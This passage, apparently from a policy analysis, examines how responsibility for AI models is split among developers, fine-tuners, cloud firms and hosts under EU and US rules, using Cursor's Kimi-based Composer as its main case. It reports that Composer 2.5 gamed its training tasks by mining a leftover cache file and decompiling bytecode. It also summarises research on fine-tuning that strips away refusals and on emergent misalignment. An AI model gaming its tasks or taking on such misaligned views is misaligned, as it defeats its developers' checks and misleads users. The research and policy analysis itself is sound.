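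In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others, under an authorised commercial partnership. The criticism was about the effect on customers, since a business that didn't know Cursor used Kimi could not look up tests of Kimi or apply its own policy on Chinese models.

The base model's origin later became a political problem too. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in November two committees of the US House of Representatives used Anysphere as an example of an American company deploying Chinese open-weight models. Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out such models, according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models Its Own Coding Tool* (Faisal, 2026). The word "deploying"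 makes Cursor sound like a user of someone else's model, which understates how much training it did.

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains who did what. Cursor compared several open models and chose Kimi K2.5. It trained Kimi on a large dataset, mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on software tasks that imitated real sessions in its editor. Fireworks ran the model while it attempted those tasks. A separate cluster used the results to adjust the weights and sent Fireworks an update after every training step. Fireworks therefore supplied part of the computing for training, but Cursor chose the data, the tasks and the rewards.

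### How much of the training was Cursor's?

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said Kimi accounted for roughly a quarter of the compute used to make Composer 2, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The Decoder reports the same statement as a quarter of the pretraining, which would exclude reinforcement learning.

The first version is much more plausible. If the quarter referred only to pretraining, Cursor's continued pretraining would have taken three times as much compute as all of Moonshot's pretraining. If Moonshot used 30 trillion tokens, Cursor would have needed about 90 trillion, mostly of code. Reinforcement learning probably accounts for much of Cursor's share instead. Cursor also described Composer 2.5 in terms of all its training. Its *Composer* page attributes 85% of that model's compute to Cursor's own additional training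 and reinforcement learning. Build Fast with AI's *Cursor Composer 2.5* (2026) reads the accompanying chart as giving 7.5% each to Kimi K2.5 and the earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.

These shares can be turned into rough totals. The technical report gives Kimi K2.5 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token, but no token count. The 30 trillion tokens used here are an assumption, covering both of Moonshot's stages. The usual rule of thumb then gives:

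6 × 32 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 operations

| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi's share of the compute | About 25% | 15% |
| Kimi's compute (assumed 30 trillion tokens) | 5.8 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| Cursor's compute | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Total | 2.3 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Cursor's compute divided by Kimi's | 3 | 5.7 |
| Kimi tokens needed for a total of 10^25 | 13 trillion | 7.8 trillion |
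| Kimi tokens needed for a total of 10^26 | 130 trillion | 78 trillion |

The last two rows show how wrong the assumption would have to be to change a legal result. Both totals would pass the EU's 10^25 threshold even if Moonshot had used only 15 trillion tokens. Neither would approach the 10^26 threshold in California and New York unless Moonshot had used several times the assumed amount.

"About a quarter" could also mean anything from 20% to 30%, which would put Composer 2's total between 1.9 × 10^25 and 2.9 × 10^25. If the share were 30% and Moonshot had used only 15 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold. It is also unclear from Robinson's reported statement whether "compute" means operations, chip-hours or money. Cursor's newer chips and low-precision arithmetic could make the share quite different under each measure. If the quarter covered only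 pretraining, the total would exceed 2.3 × 10^25 by an unknown amount.

The total may also keep growing. Cursor says it trains Composer on interactions with real users and can release improved versions several times a day. An estimate for the model Cursor launched in March may therefore be too low for the version customers used a month later.

### The initial developer under the US guidance

Under NIST's draft guidelines, Moonshot is probably the initial developer of Kimi K2.5, since it designed and trained that model and decided to publish it. The guidelines are less clear about Composer 2. Their glossary treats a fine-tuned version offered by a third party as another way of distributing the original model, which would keep Moonshot as the initial developer and make Cursor a downstream modifier and deployer.

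But NIST's reasons for concentrating on initial developers apply better to Cursor than to Moonshot. Cursor knows how it changed the model, could act before and during most of the training, and controls access to Composer 2. According to VentureBeat, Cursor gave no indication that it offered Composer 2 outside its own products. Moonshot therefore can't observe how people use Composer 2, restrict an account or withdraw the model.

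Cursor also learned things about the model that Moonshot could not have known. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the model found ways to cheat on its training tasks. In one task, Composer 2.5 had to rebuild a deleted feature. It found a leftover cache file, worked out the file's format and recovered part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. Moonshot could learn little from its tests of Kimi K2.5 about behaviour that developed during Cursor's training.

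The better answer is to treat Cursor as the initial developer of Composer 2 and Moonshot as the initial developer of Kimi K2.5. The draft doesn't clearly support this, because it doesn't define when retraining produces a new model. This matters little while the guidelines are voluntary, but a company could read them in good faith and conclude that Moonshot should run most of the tests on Composer 2.

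### Is a coding model general-purpose?

Cursor's duties in the EU depend first on whether Composer 2 is a general-purpose model. Sanger gave the best argument that it isn't. According to The Decoder, he told Bloomberg that Cursor had trained the model only on code data, and said: "It won't help you do your taxes. It won't be able to write poems."

That is hard to reconcile with the technical report, which describes Kimi K2.5 as a strong general-purpose model that Cursor then specialised. Cursor's additional data was mostly code, but Kimi's wasn't, and further training doesn't normally erase everything a model could do before. Besides completing lines of code, Composer 2 can answer questions, write plans, search the web, run commands and monitor long jobs.

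Composer 2 easily passes the European Commission's usual test for a general-purpose model, because it generates language and was trained with roughly 200 times the compute the test requires. The Commission allows exceptions, so Cursor could try to show that the model is competent only at programming. The model's abilities matter more here than Cursor's marketing, and Cursor would probably fail because software work involves many different tasks and the model takes instructions in ordinary language.

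California and New York count a model as a foundation model only if it is designed for general output, which slightly strengthens the argument that their laws don't cover a specialist coding model. Composer 2 falls outside both laws anyway because its compute is too low.

### The provider under the EU AI Act

If Composer 2 is general-purpose and Cursor offers it in the EU, Cursor is almost certainly its provider. A company that modifies a model normally becomes a provider once it uses a third of the original model's training compute. Cursor used about three times Kimi's training compute for Composer 2, which is nine times that threshold. For Composer 2.5, it used about 17 times the threshold.

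This result is much more reliable than the totals because it depends only on each company's share of the compute. If Moonshot had used twice as many tokens, the estimates for both companies would double and the ratio would stay the same. Cursor would be at or below the threshold only if Kimi accounted for at least three-quarters of Composer 2's compute, instead of about one-quarter.

Cursor could argue that some of the compute at Fireworks doesn't count because it was used to generate attempts rather than adjust weights. This argument looks weak, since the Commission counts compute used to generate non-public outputs for training. It also wouldn't help much, because Cursor would have to exclude almost 90% of its compute to get below the one-third threshold.

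Compute is only the Commission's proxy for a significant change, and benchmarks give a more mixed picture of Composer 2's capabilities. These are the scores in the technical report:

| Test | Kimi K2.5, as Cursor measured it | Kimi K2.5, as its maker reported it | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (Cursor's own tasks) | 36.0 | None | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

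The improvement is large on CursorBench, but Cursor designed that test around its own product. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the improvement almost disappears if we accept Moonshot's figure for Kimi. The gain on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, is better evidence of a significant change. But a firm could triple a model's compute and improve it only modestly on some tasks, so the one-third rule is a more reliable measure of how much compute a firm added than of how much the model changed.

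Cursor offers Composer 2 only inside its own editor, but selling the editor in the EU also places the model on the market there. Running part of the training for Cursor doesn't make Fireworks a provider. Moonshot isn't the provider of Composer 2, though it remains the provider of Kimi K2.5 if it placed that model on the EU market.

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists Composer 2.5's additional training data as undisclosed. If Cursor counted as a provider, it would have to publish a summary of that data. The partial exemption for open-source models wouldn't apply, because Cursor hasn't released Composer's own weights.

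A provider's duties would have required Cursor to document its modification, which it could hardly have done without identifying Kimi. But the Act doesn't require a provider to publish its full technical documentation, so the AI Office might have known about Kimi before Cursor's customers did.

### Systemic risk

Kimi K2.5, at an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations, falls below the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Composer 2 exceeds it. The Commission counts the compute used for both the original model and the modification, though Cursor's share alone, at 1.7 × 10^25, would be enough. Cursor may therefore have turned a model without the extra duties for systemic risk into one with them.

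The Act would let Cursor argue that Composer doesn't pose systemic risk, despite the compute used to train it. Its best argument would be that the model specialises in programming, although that skill is also useful for cyberattacks.

This result is less certain than Cursor's status as provider because it depends on an absolute figure. For Composer 2, it depends partly on how many tokens Moonshot used, which Cursor may know but the public can't confirm from Cursor's publications. The margin is wider for Composer 2.5. That model launched on 18 May without a system card, the document in which many AI companies describe a model's risks and tests, according to *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026). Outsiders therefore had less evidence about how Cursor had tested the model. This doesn't prove that Cursor broke the law, since the Act doesn't require a document of that name and companies can send their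 risk assessments to the AI Office privately.

### Frontier developers in California and New York

Neither version of Composer makes anyone a frontier developer. Composer 2's estimated total is less than a quarter of the 10^26 threshold, and Composer 2.5's is less than two-fifths. Both totals include Moonshot's computing, so we don't need to settle the difficult question of whether Cursor must count it as its own.

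Cursor advertised Composer 2 as "frontier-level at coding", and on some tests its results were close to those of leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Whether the state laws apply doesn't depend on such results. A specialised model can compete with the best general models at one kind of work while using far less compute. California wouldn't require a transparency report for Composer 2 from either Cursor or Moonshot.

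The revenue test doesn't change this, since it only separates large frontier developers from smaller ones. Cursor might have been close to the $500 million threshold on its own. Its annual recurring revenue rose from $100 million to about $500 million between January and June 2025, according to The Decoder. Recurring revenue is a yearly rate, so if it rose steadily, Cursor earned roughly $150 million in those six months and needed another $350 million in the second half of the year to reach the threshold. At its rate of growth, that was quite possible.

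### What SpaceX's purchase changes

SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere on 14 August 2026 for a reported $60 billion (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). Anysphere became a wholly owned subsidiary (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*), so the two companies are now affiliates under the California and New York laws. SpaceX earns billions of dollars a year, so Cursor meets the revenue test for any frontier model it trains from now on. The laws don't expressly state whether a company must have been an affiliate during the year whose revenue counts, but the natural reading is that current affiliates count.

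For Composer 2 and 2.5, the purchase makes almost no difference. Additional revenue can't turn a model below 10^26 operations into a frontier model. If Cursor sold the two models in the EU, it had already placed them on the market there, and a new owner doesn't change that. The editor has since been renamed Grok Build, after SpaceX's Grok models. The AI Act's rule on rebranding covers high-risk systems, not general-purpose models, so the new name probably doesn't make SpaceX the provider of Composer.

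In May, Cursor said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, using ten times more total compute. If that means ten times Composer 2.5's total, training would take about 3.8 × 10^26 operations, well above the state threshold. Even if Kimi was trained on only 15 trillion tokens, the estimate would be 1.9 × 10^26.

Before the purchase, two independent companies were training the model jointly. SpaceXAI supplied more than computers, since Cursor said the partners were also combining their data and training techniques. Each could therefore have initiated the training of a model that they expected to pass 10^26 operations, and both could have been frontier developers. Now that one owns the other, California could hold SpaceX responsible if it directs the project, Cursor if it runs the training, or both. Any company held responsible would be a large frontier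 developer and would have to publish a safety framework. Because the model is trained from scratch, no outside base-model developer, such as Moonshot, would share responsibility.

In its August announcement, Cursor (2026) called Grok 4.6, released that week, an early look at what the companies could build together. Cursor didn't identify Grok 4.6 as the larger model it had announced in May, so the estimate above shouldn't be applied to Grok 4.6.

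### Who is responsible under each text

The results below come from an analysis of the published texts using estimated compute, not from rulings by a regulator or court. They assume that both companies offer their models in the EU.

| Text | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 and 2.5 | What could change the result for Composer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's second draft (voluntary) | Moonshot is the initial developer | Moonshot on the glossary's wording; Cursor on NIST's reasons for the term | A rule on when retraining creates a new model |
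| EU AI Act, provider | Moonshot | Cursor | A finding that Composer isn't general-purpose |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Not presumed | Presumed, so Cursor has the extra duties | A much lower token count for Kimi, or a successful challenge to the presumption |
| California's SB 53 | No frontier developer | No frontier developer | A total above 10^26 operations |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No frontier developer | No frontier developer | A total above 10^26 operations |

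## Data suppliers, cloud companies and model hosts

Moonshot and Cursor both trained the model that became Composer 2. Many other companies contribute to a model without training it. They sell the data, rent out the chips, or store and run the finished model. A law could treat these companies as developers, give them separate duties, or give them no duties.

### Data suppliers

A model can pick up a dangerous skill from data that nobody chose for that purpose. Moonshot published an unusually detailed example in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer open-weight model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as the amount of later training increased. Moonshot traced this to security material scattered through the general mid-training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Mid-training is a stage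 between the first broad training and the more specialised training that follows. Maier says that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose. That is a fair description of the mid-training data, but less so of the reinforcement learning, because someone had to include the security tasks.

Before the open release, Moonshot removed security-related data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It measured the effect on its own benchmark of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It then had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice, with the software's defences switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives Moonshot's results for two other models:

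| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, without the security data | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with the security data | 90.5% |

Removing the data doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%. But the version trained with the data had improved on K3 by 57.2 percentage points, and the removal reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, about a sixth. Most of the improvement probably came from better general coding, which is hard to separate from skill at finding flaws in code. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so the removal probably had little effect on what K3 had already learned.

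The remaining ability is considerable. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute compared the two models on new cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. K3.1 Pro did about as well on three of them as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June. Neither model completed the hardest range.

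*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim as not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot had not promised a harmless model, and matching a five-month-old closed model is consistent with its aim. However, Anthropic can monitor and restrict its own model, while Moonshot can't do this for downloaded copies of K3.1 Pro.

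Moonshot itself made the decision about the data, and a supplier probably couldn't have made it instead. A firm that sold Moonshot ordinary code would have had little reason to expect the model to gain hacking skills from it. The firm also couldn't have measured the effect, because that required comparing two versions of the trained model. Treating this firm as a developer would make it responsible for testing and controlling a model it had never seen.

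A company can become a data supplier without its consent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. If the accusation is true, Anthropic contributed to K3 unwillingly, and it would make no sense to call it one of K3's developers.

A company that sells hacking tasks for reinforcement learning, by contrast, designs them to teach a particular skill and usually knows who is buying them. It still doesn't decide whether to use the tasks or release the model, so it shouldn't count as a developer. But it could reasonably be required to describe the tasks accurately, warn customers about the skills the tasks teach and check who wants the most dangerous ones. Data suppliers aren't among the eight groups in NIST's second draft, so these duties would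 be new even as voluntary guidance.

### Suppliers under the AI Act

The EU has a broader rule on suppliers, but it applies only to high-risk systems. Article 25(4) of the AI Act, in the current text published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tools, services, components or processes used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Both companies are responsible for making the agreement, but this duty doesn't make the supplier a provider.

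Data isn't on this list. If the hospital's medical assistant searches a drug database each time a nurse asks a question, the database is probably a component or a service. A dataset that Heron's maker used once, to train the model, is harder to fit into the list. Even if it counted, its supplier would have a contract with Heron's maker and might never have heard of the company that built the assistant.

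Article 25(4) exempts people who offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence. This makes sense for a volunteer who publishes a document-search program and can't sign a contract with every company that uses it. But the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. So if the medical assistant is a high-risk system, its builder doesn't need an agreement with the author of the search program but does need one with Heron's maker, even though Heron was free to download.

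The difference is justified, because a builder can inspect the code of a search program but can't learn a model's weaknesses by reading its weights. It is less clear how Heron's maker is supposed to reach agreements with thousands of builders it doesn't know. Standard terms published with the weights might be enough if they promised real help and each builder accepted them. The AI Office is allowed to recommend free template terms for such contracts, but the provision that allows this mentions tools, services, components and processes, not models.

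A supplier should also use the agreement to protect its trade secrets. Article 25 expressly protects trade secrets when one provider replaces another and when a product manufacturer becomes the provider, but it has no such express protection for suppliers.

### Cloud companies

A company that rents out chips supplies something that no large model can do without, but it has no say in what the model learns. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Lennart Heim and seven co-authors propose that such companies act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. They compare this to banks, which check their customers' identities, and airlines, which keep passenger records and can refuse boarding. Cloud companies would have four roles:

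| Role | What the cloud company would do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | Protect weights, training data and trade secrets from theft | It can't make up for poor security at the AI company |
| Record | Keep basic information on who used how much computing | Each company has only its own records |
| Verify | Check customers' identities, and compare the type and size of a job with what the customer reported | It can't see which data the customer used or whether the customer ran a particular safety test |
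| Enforce | Limit or refuse computing to customers who break the rules | It needs clear rules and legal authority from the government |

These roles would add to developers' duties, not replace them. They also match powers that most cloud companies already have.

A customer could try to avoid notice by splitting a training run among several cloud companies. Heim and colleagues reply that this is difficult for the largest models, because each new generation needs about ten times as much computing as the last. Suppose cloud companies had to report any customer that used more than 10^26 operations. Someone training a model with 1.2 × 10^27 operations would have to divide the work among at least 12 companies to avoid being reported, and few companies have that much capacity to rent. Smaller models can still be very capable, and their developers may not need to split the work at all. Training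 Composer 2.5 took roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so a single cloud company could have supplied all the computing without having to report the customer.

The proposal also depends on the cloud company being independent of its customer. Google trains models in its own data centres, and other developers have close financial ties to their cloud companies, so both sides may want to hide a violation. Heim and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers and having regulators inspect such companies directly. Without these measures, the scheme would be weakest for some of the largest developers.

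Privacy is a more serious objection when the records concern foreign customers, who may fear that a government will use the records for other purposes. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. They propose limiting the risk by covering only the few companies that train or run very large models, and by having cloud companies report only suspected violations. These limits would make the scheme much less intrusive, but the second would leave cloud companies to decide what looks suspicious.

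### US rules on identifying cloud customers

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce (2024) published a much broader draft rule that would have made US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. This requirement came from an executive order issued in the last days of President Trump's first term. A second requirement came from President Biden's order on AI. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that a cloud company would have had to report any transaction with a foreign person that it knew "could result" in a large AI model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. Knowing included being aware of a high probability that this could happen, so a company couldn't have avoided reporting by choosing not to investigate.

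According to Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order*, the proposal would have required cloud companies to judge which customers might be training such a model. This was the weakest part of the proposal, because a cloud company can measure how much computing a customer uses but has no good way to predict what an unfinished model will be able to do. Even Moonshot had to test K3.1 Pro to find out how well it could hack.

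The identity checks would also have applied to many companies that never host large training runs. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) describes the coalition's members as mostly small and medium-sized businesses. Heim and colleagues support customer checks but warned that some of the measures proposed at the time might be too broad.

The rule never took effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an AI policy database, lists it as proposed but not enacted. Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, removing the original basis for the reports on AI training but not for the identity checks.

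In November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced a different kind of customer check through its export controls. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restricts the supply of advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies and certain others. Data centres must find out who owns or controls their customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November, and the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

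The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At the speed the European Commission assumes for an H100, that many chips would take more than eight years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train a frontier model. It is a trade restriction that includes customer checks, and it is not a substitute for the 2024 proposal. It depends mainly on where the customer or its parent company has its headquarters, so it does nothing about an American customer training a dangerous model.

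Neither rule treats a cloud company as a developer, and that is right for a company that only rents out chips. It should have separate duties to protect what customers store, know who its largest customers are and keep records of how much computing they use. Customers who train models on those chips should remain responsible for judging what the models can do.

### Storing a model and running it

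A website that stores Heron for download can influence who gets the model and what they know about it, but not what it can do. In the Commission's repository example, the provider is the company that uploads the model, not the website. The website can still set useful conditions before anything goes wrong. It could require uploaders to name the model they started from, describe what they changed and state whether they removed any safeguards. It could also ban models advertised for crime and check the identity of people who download the most capable models.

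These conditions require much less work than testing every upload, which a site with many thousands of models couldn't realistically do. They depend on uploaders telling the truth, but a false statement would at least give the site a clear reason to remove the model.

A host that runs Heron for customers has more influence, because it handles every request. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, has an entry on an earlier Kimi model that names Moonshot as the developer and Together AI, which runs models for others, as the deployer. The entry reports a test of whether the model would reproduce passages from its training documents, and the model passed six of nine attempts. Nine attempts are too few to judge the model, but the two companies could clearly respond to a failure in different ways. Moonshot could choose different training documents for its next model. Together AI could block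 the passages from appearing in answers, but it couldn't remove them from the model without changing the weights.

The host's separate duties should therefore cover how it runs its service. Before offering an open-weight model, it should decide which uses to forbid, what to filter, how to identify customers and which records to keep. These decisions matter more for open-weight models because the developer's own filters and account checks don't come with the weights. But if each host sets its own rules, a customer whom one host rejects can go to a more permissive one, so there is a good case for setting minimum rules by law.

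A developer could try to set that minimum through its licence. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot released K3's weights under a restrictive licence, and a similar licence could require hosts to filter requests. But the developer would have to enforce the licence, and a company that wants its model widely used may not want to sue the hosts that offer it.

### Who trains the model in a fine-tuning service?

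Some hosts also sell fine-tuning, which makes it much harder to say that they only run someone else's model. In the OpenAI service mentioned earlier, which Qian and colleagues described in December 2025, the two companies divide the work like this:

| Contribution | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Original model | OpenAI |
| Training examples | Customer |
| Training method and computing | OpenAI |
| Decision to fine-tune | Customer |
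| Storing and running the new version | OpenAI |
| Product built on it | Customer |

The training data for CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' legal assistant, consisted of about 30,000 legal questions, which lawyers, other specialists and engineers refined over six months.

OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models, but we can use Heron to get a rough idea of the compute involved. If each question and its answer took up 1,000 tokens and the service went through the whole set three times, it would process 90 million tokens. Fine-tuning Heron on them would take about 2.2 × 10^19 operations, or 0.0006% of the compute used in its original training. Compute is a poor measure of the customer's contribution here, because most of the effort went into the questions.

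In ordinary language, both OpenAI and the customer trained the new version. The wording in California and New York also fits both companies, since OpenAI "trained" the version and the customer "initiated" the training. However, fine-tuning on this scale shouldn't make the customer a frontier developer.

A more useful test is what each company can do about the result. Only OpenAI can compare the new weights with the old ones, repeat its safety tests on the new version under realistic conditions and refuse to run it. OpenAI should therefore count as the developer for safeguards against misuse. It can include the cost of testing in its prices, because it charges for the fine-tuning and for each later use. The customer should be responsible for whether the assistant gives sound legal answers, because its lawyers can judge them.

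Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the examples are harmless, so reading a customer's data wouldn't be enough to catch the problem. Testing the fine-tuned model would detect at least some of this damage. OpenAI could do that without any employee reading the customer's files, which would help answer an objection it might raise, that it can't be responsible for data it didn't choose, especially if the data is confidential.

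The answer changes if the customer receives the weights. Suppose a cloud company fine-tunes Heron on a clinic's data, using its own training method, and then gives the clinic the new version to run on its own computers. Until the handover, the cloud company can test the model and withhold it, but after that only the clinic can change or stop it, so the clinic should be the developer of its version. The cloud company should have a separate duty to share any test results and warn the clinic about weakened safeguards, since the clinic probably can't discover these itself.

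Cursor's arrangement with Fireworks is an easier case. Cursor chose both the data and the rewards, so it was clearly the one training the model.

### Contributing to a model and controlling it

A company can contribute something essential to a model without having any control over the model. Heron couldn't exist without its training text or its chips, but neither supplier can decide what Heron will refuse to do or whether its maker will release it. A company should count as a developer if it can decide at least one of these things. A contract can give a contributor that power. For instance, a data supplier with the right to approve Heron's release would share control of that decision and should share responsibility for it.

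This test would be too easy to escape if it covered only current control. Moonshot gave up most of its control over K3.1 Pro when it published the weights in November, but it had already decided what data to remove, how to test the result and whether 81% was low enough for an open release. It should remain responsible for those decisions, which its data suppliers and cloud companies never had the power to make.

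## Who tests which version of the model, and by what measures

A company can test a model thoroughly and still learn little about the product that people eventually use. By the time a nurse types a question into the medical assistant from the earlier examples, one firm has retrained Heron, another has added a document search and filters, and a hospital has decided which staff may use it. There are therefore four things to test, and no company is well placed to test them all:

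| What to test | Who has access | What these testers know | What they often don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (Heron) | Its maker; after an open release, anyone with suitable hardware | The maker knows the training data and earlier results | How others will change the model |
| Modified model (the medical version) | The firm that fine-tuned it and anyone who receives the weights | The firm knows what it changed | The original training data and unpublished results |
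| Product with its safeguards (the assistant) | The application builder; outsiders usually only as customers | The builder knows the prompts, tools and filters | Weaknesses that earlier testers found in the model |
| Product in use (the assistant on the wards) | The hospital; the host sees requests and answers, within privacy limits | The hospital knows the real questions and their consequences | Why the model failed |

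Some results carry over from one row to the next. If Heron can explain how to make a dangerous chemical, the medical version probably can too, because light fine-tuning rarely removes knowledge. But the medical version may not refuse the requests that Heron refuses. A test of the medical version without filters gives a rough upper limit on the harmful help the assistant can provide, unless the builder has added tools that make the model more capable. A test of the finished assistant can't show whether nurses will check its answers when they are busy.

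Results carry over even less well in the other direction. A filter that blocks every harmful answer in the assistant offers no protection when someone runs a copy of the weights without it.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's testing advice covers the first three rows because it includes testing a model inside a product, but it doesn't specify who runs each test.

### Testing what an attacker could do with the base model

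Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it also tested versions it had made more dangerous. OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. Under OpenAI's own safety framework, a model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help to create known threats.

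In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not train a similar model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing, one to do well on biology tasks with a web browser, and one to solve hacking challenges. They then compared these versions with other open models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High.

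The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight rival, with web browsing. The hacking version hardly improved. Like the other models in that comparison, it completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss-120b hadn't reached High, and the company released it.

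One of the biology tests, a set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, shows why a base developer shouldn't rely on refusals. Human experts score about 20% on it. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but the fine-tuned version scored higher than the experts. Anyone who saw only the released model's score could have concluded that the model had no useful knowledge.

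Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned their own model, gpt-oss, but not its rivals. This was a cautious choice, since it made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it probably was. But they may have underestimated the risk in other ways. They used a fairly small training dataset and simple hacking tools, and they didn't try restoring the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The result is also weak evidence about newer open models, which are much better at hacking.

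This kind of test lets the base developer estimate the worst that others could do with its model. Only the developer can act on that estimate before the weights are public. However, the estimate covers only the modifications the developer thought to try.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does to safety results

Most firms that modify a model don't want to make it more dangerous, but they can't assume that the original safety results apply to their version. Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal versions of open models. Fine-tuning for harmless purposes often caused large, inconsistent changes in measured safety, and the same model frequently improved on one safety test and got worse on another. A modifier therefore can't estimate its version's safety by subtracting a standard amount from the base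 model's score.

Medical models vary in the same way. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning made UltraMedical consistently safer but made Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe less safe, and that its effect on MedGemma depended on the model's size. The firm that made Heron's medical version couldn't know in advance which of these models its own would resemble.

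Fine-tuning for ordinary tasks seems to make models less safe on average. *SafeGene* (2026) covers five model families, each fine-tuned for four such tasks. The average success rate of harmful prompts rose from 32.21% to 39.91%. Some business data does much more damage. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, researchers trained several open models on 5,000 real message pairs from booking support. The share of harmful requests that the models firmly refused fell from 42.6% to below 10%, and the damage was worst when the messages contained personal information.

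The newest study, *Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026), also checked how far such measurements can be trusted. The researchers imitated a business that adapts a small open model for customers in several languages. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, which has 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless instructions with answers, split equally among English, Korean and Chinese. They ran the fine-tuning three times with different random settings and registered their main predictions before the second and third runs. They then gave the models 291 harmful requests in each language and used an automatic classifier to flag harmful answers.

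The share of Korean answers that were flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%. The English share rose by only 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance, so a business that tested its model only in English would have missed the problem. Leaving out the Korean data wouldn't have prevented it either, because the Korean share still rose to about 18% when the researchers trained the model on English and Chinese alone.

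Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from one of the runs without knowing which model had written them. They found increases of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, compared with 14.1 by the classifier. One author, also reading blind, found smaller increases that could have been due to chance. The classifier also flagged more of the fine-tuned model's answers to harmless Korean questions, so it was probably responding partly to a change in style. The damage seems real, but smaller than the classifier's result. The evidence from a second family of models was weaker, since only two of four readers found an increase.

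### Narrow training can change behaviour broadly

A modifier that tests only the skill it has trained can miss harmful changes in the model's other behavior. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Emergent Misalignment*, where they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The training had nothing to do with ethics or politics. Yet on a selected set of open-ended questions, the new model gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, such as arguing that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

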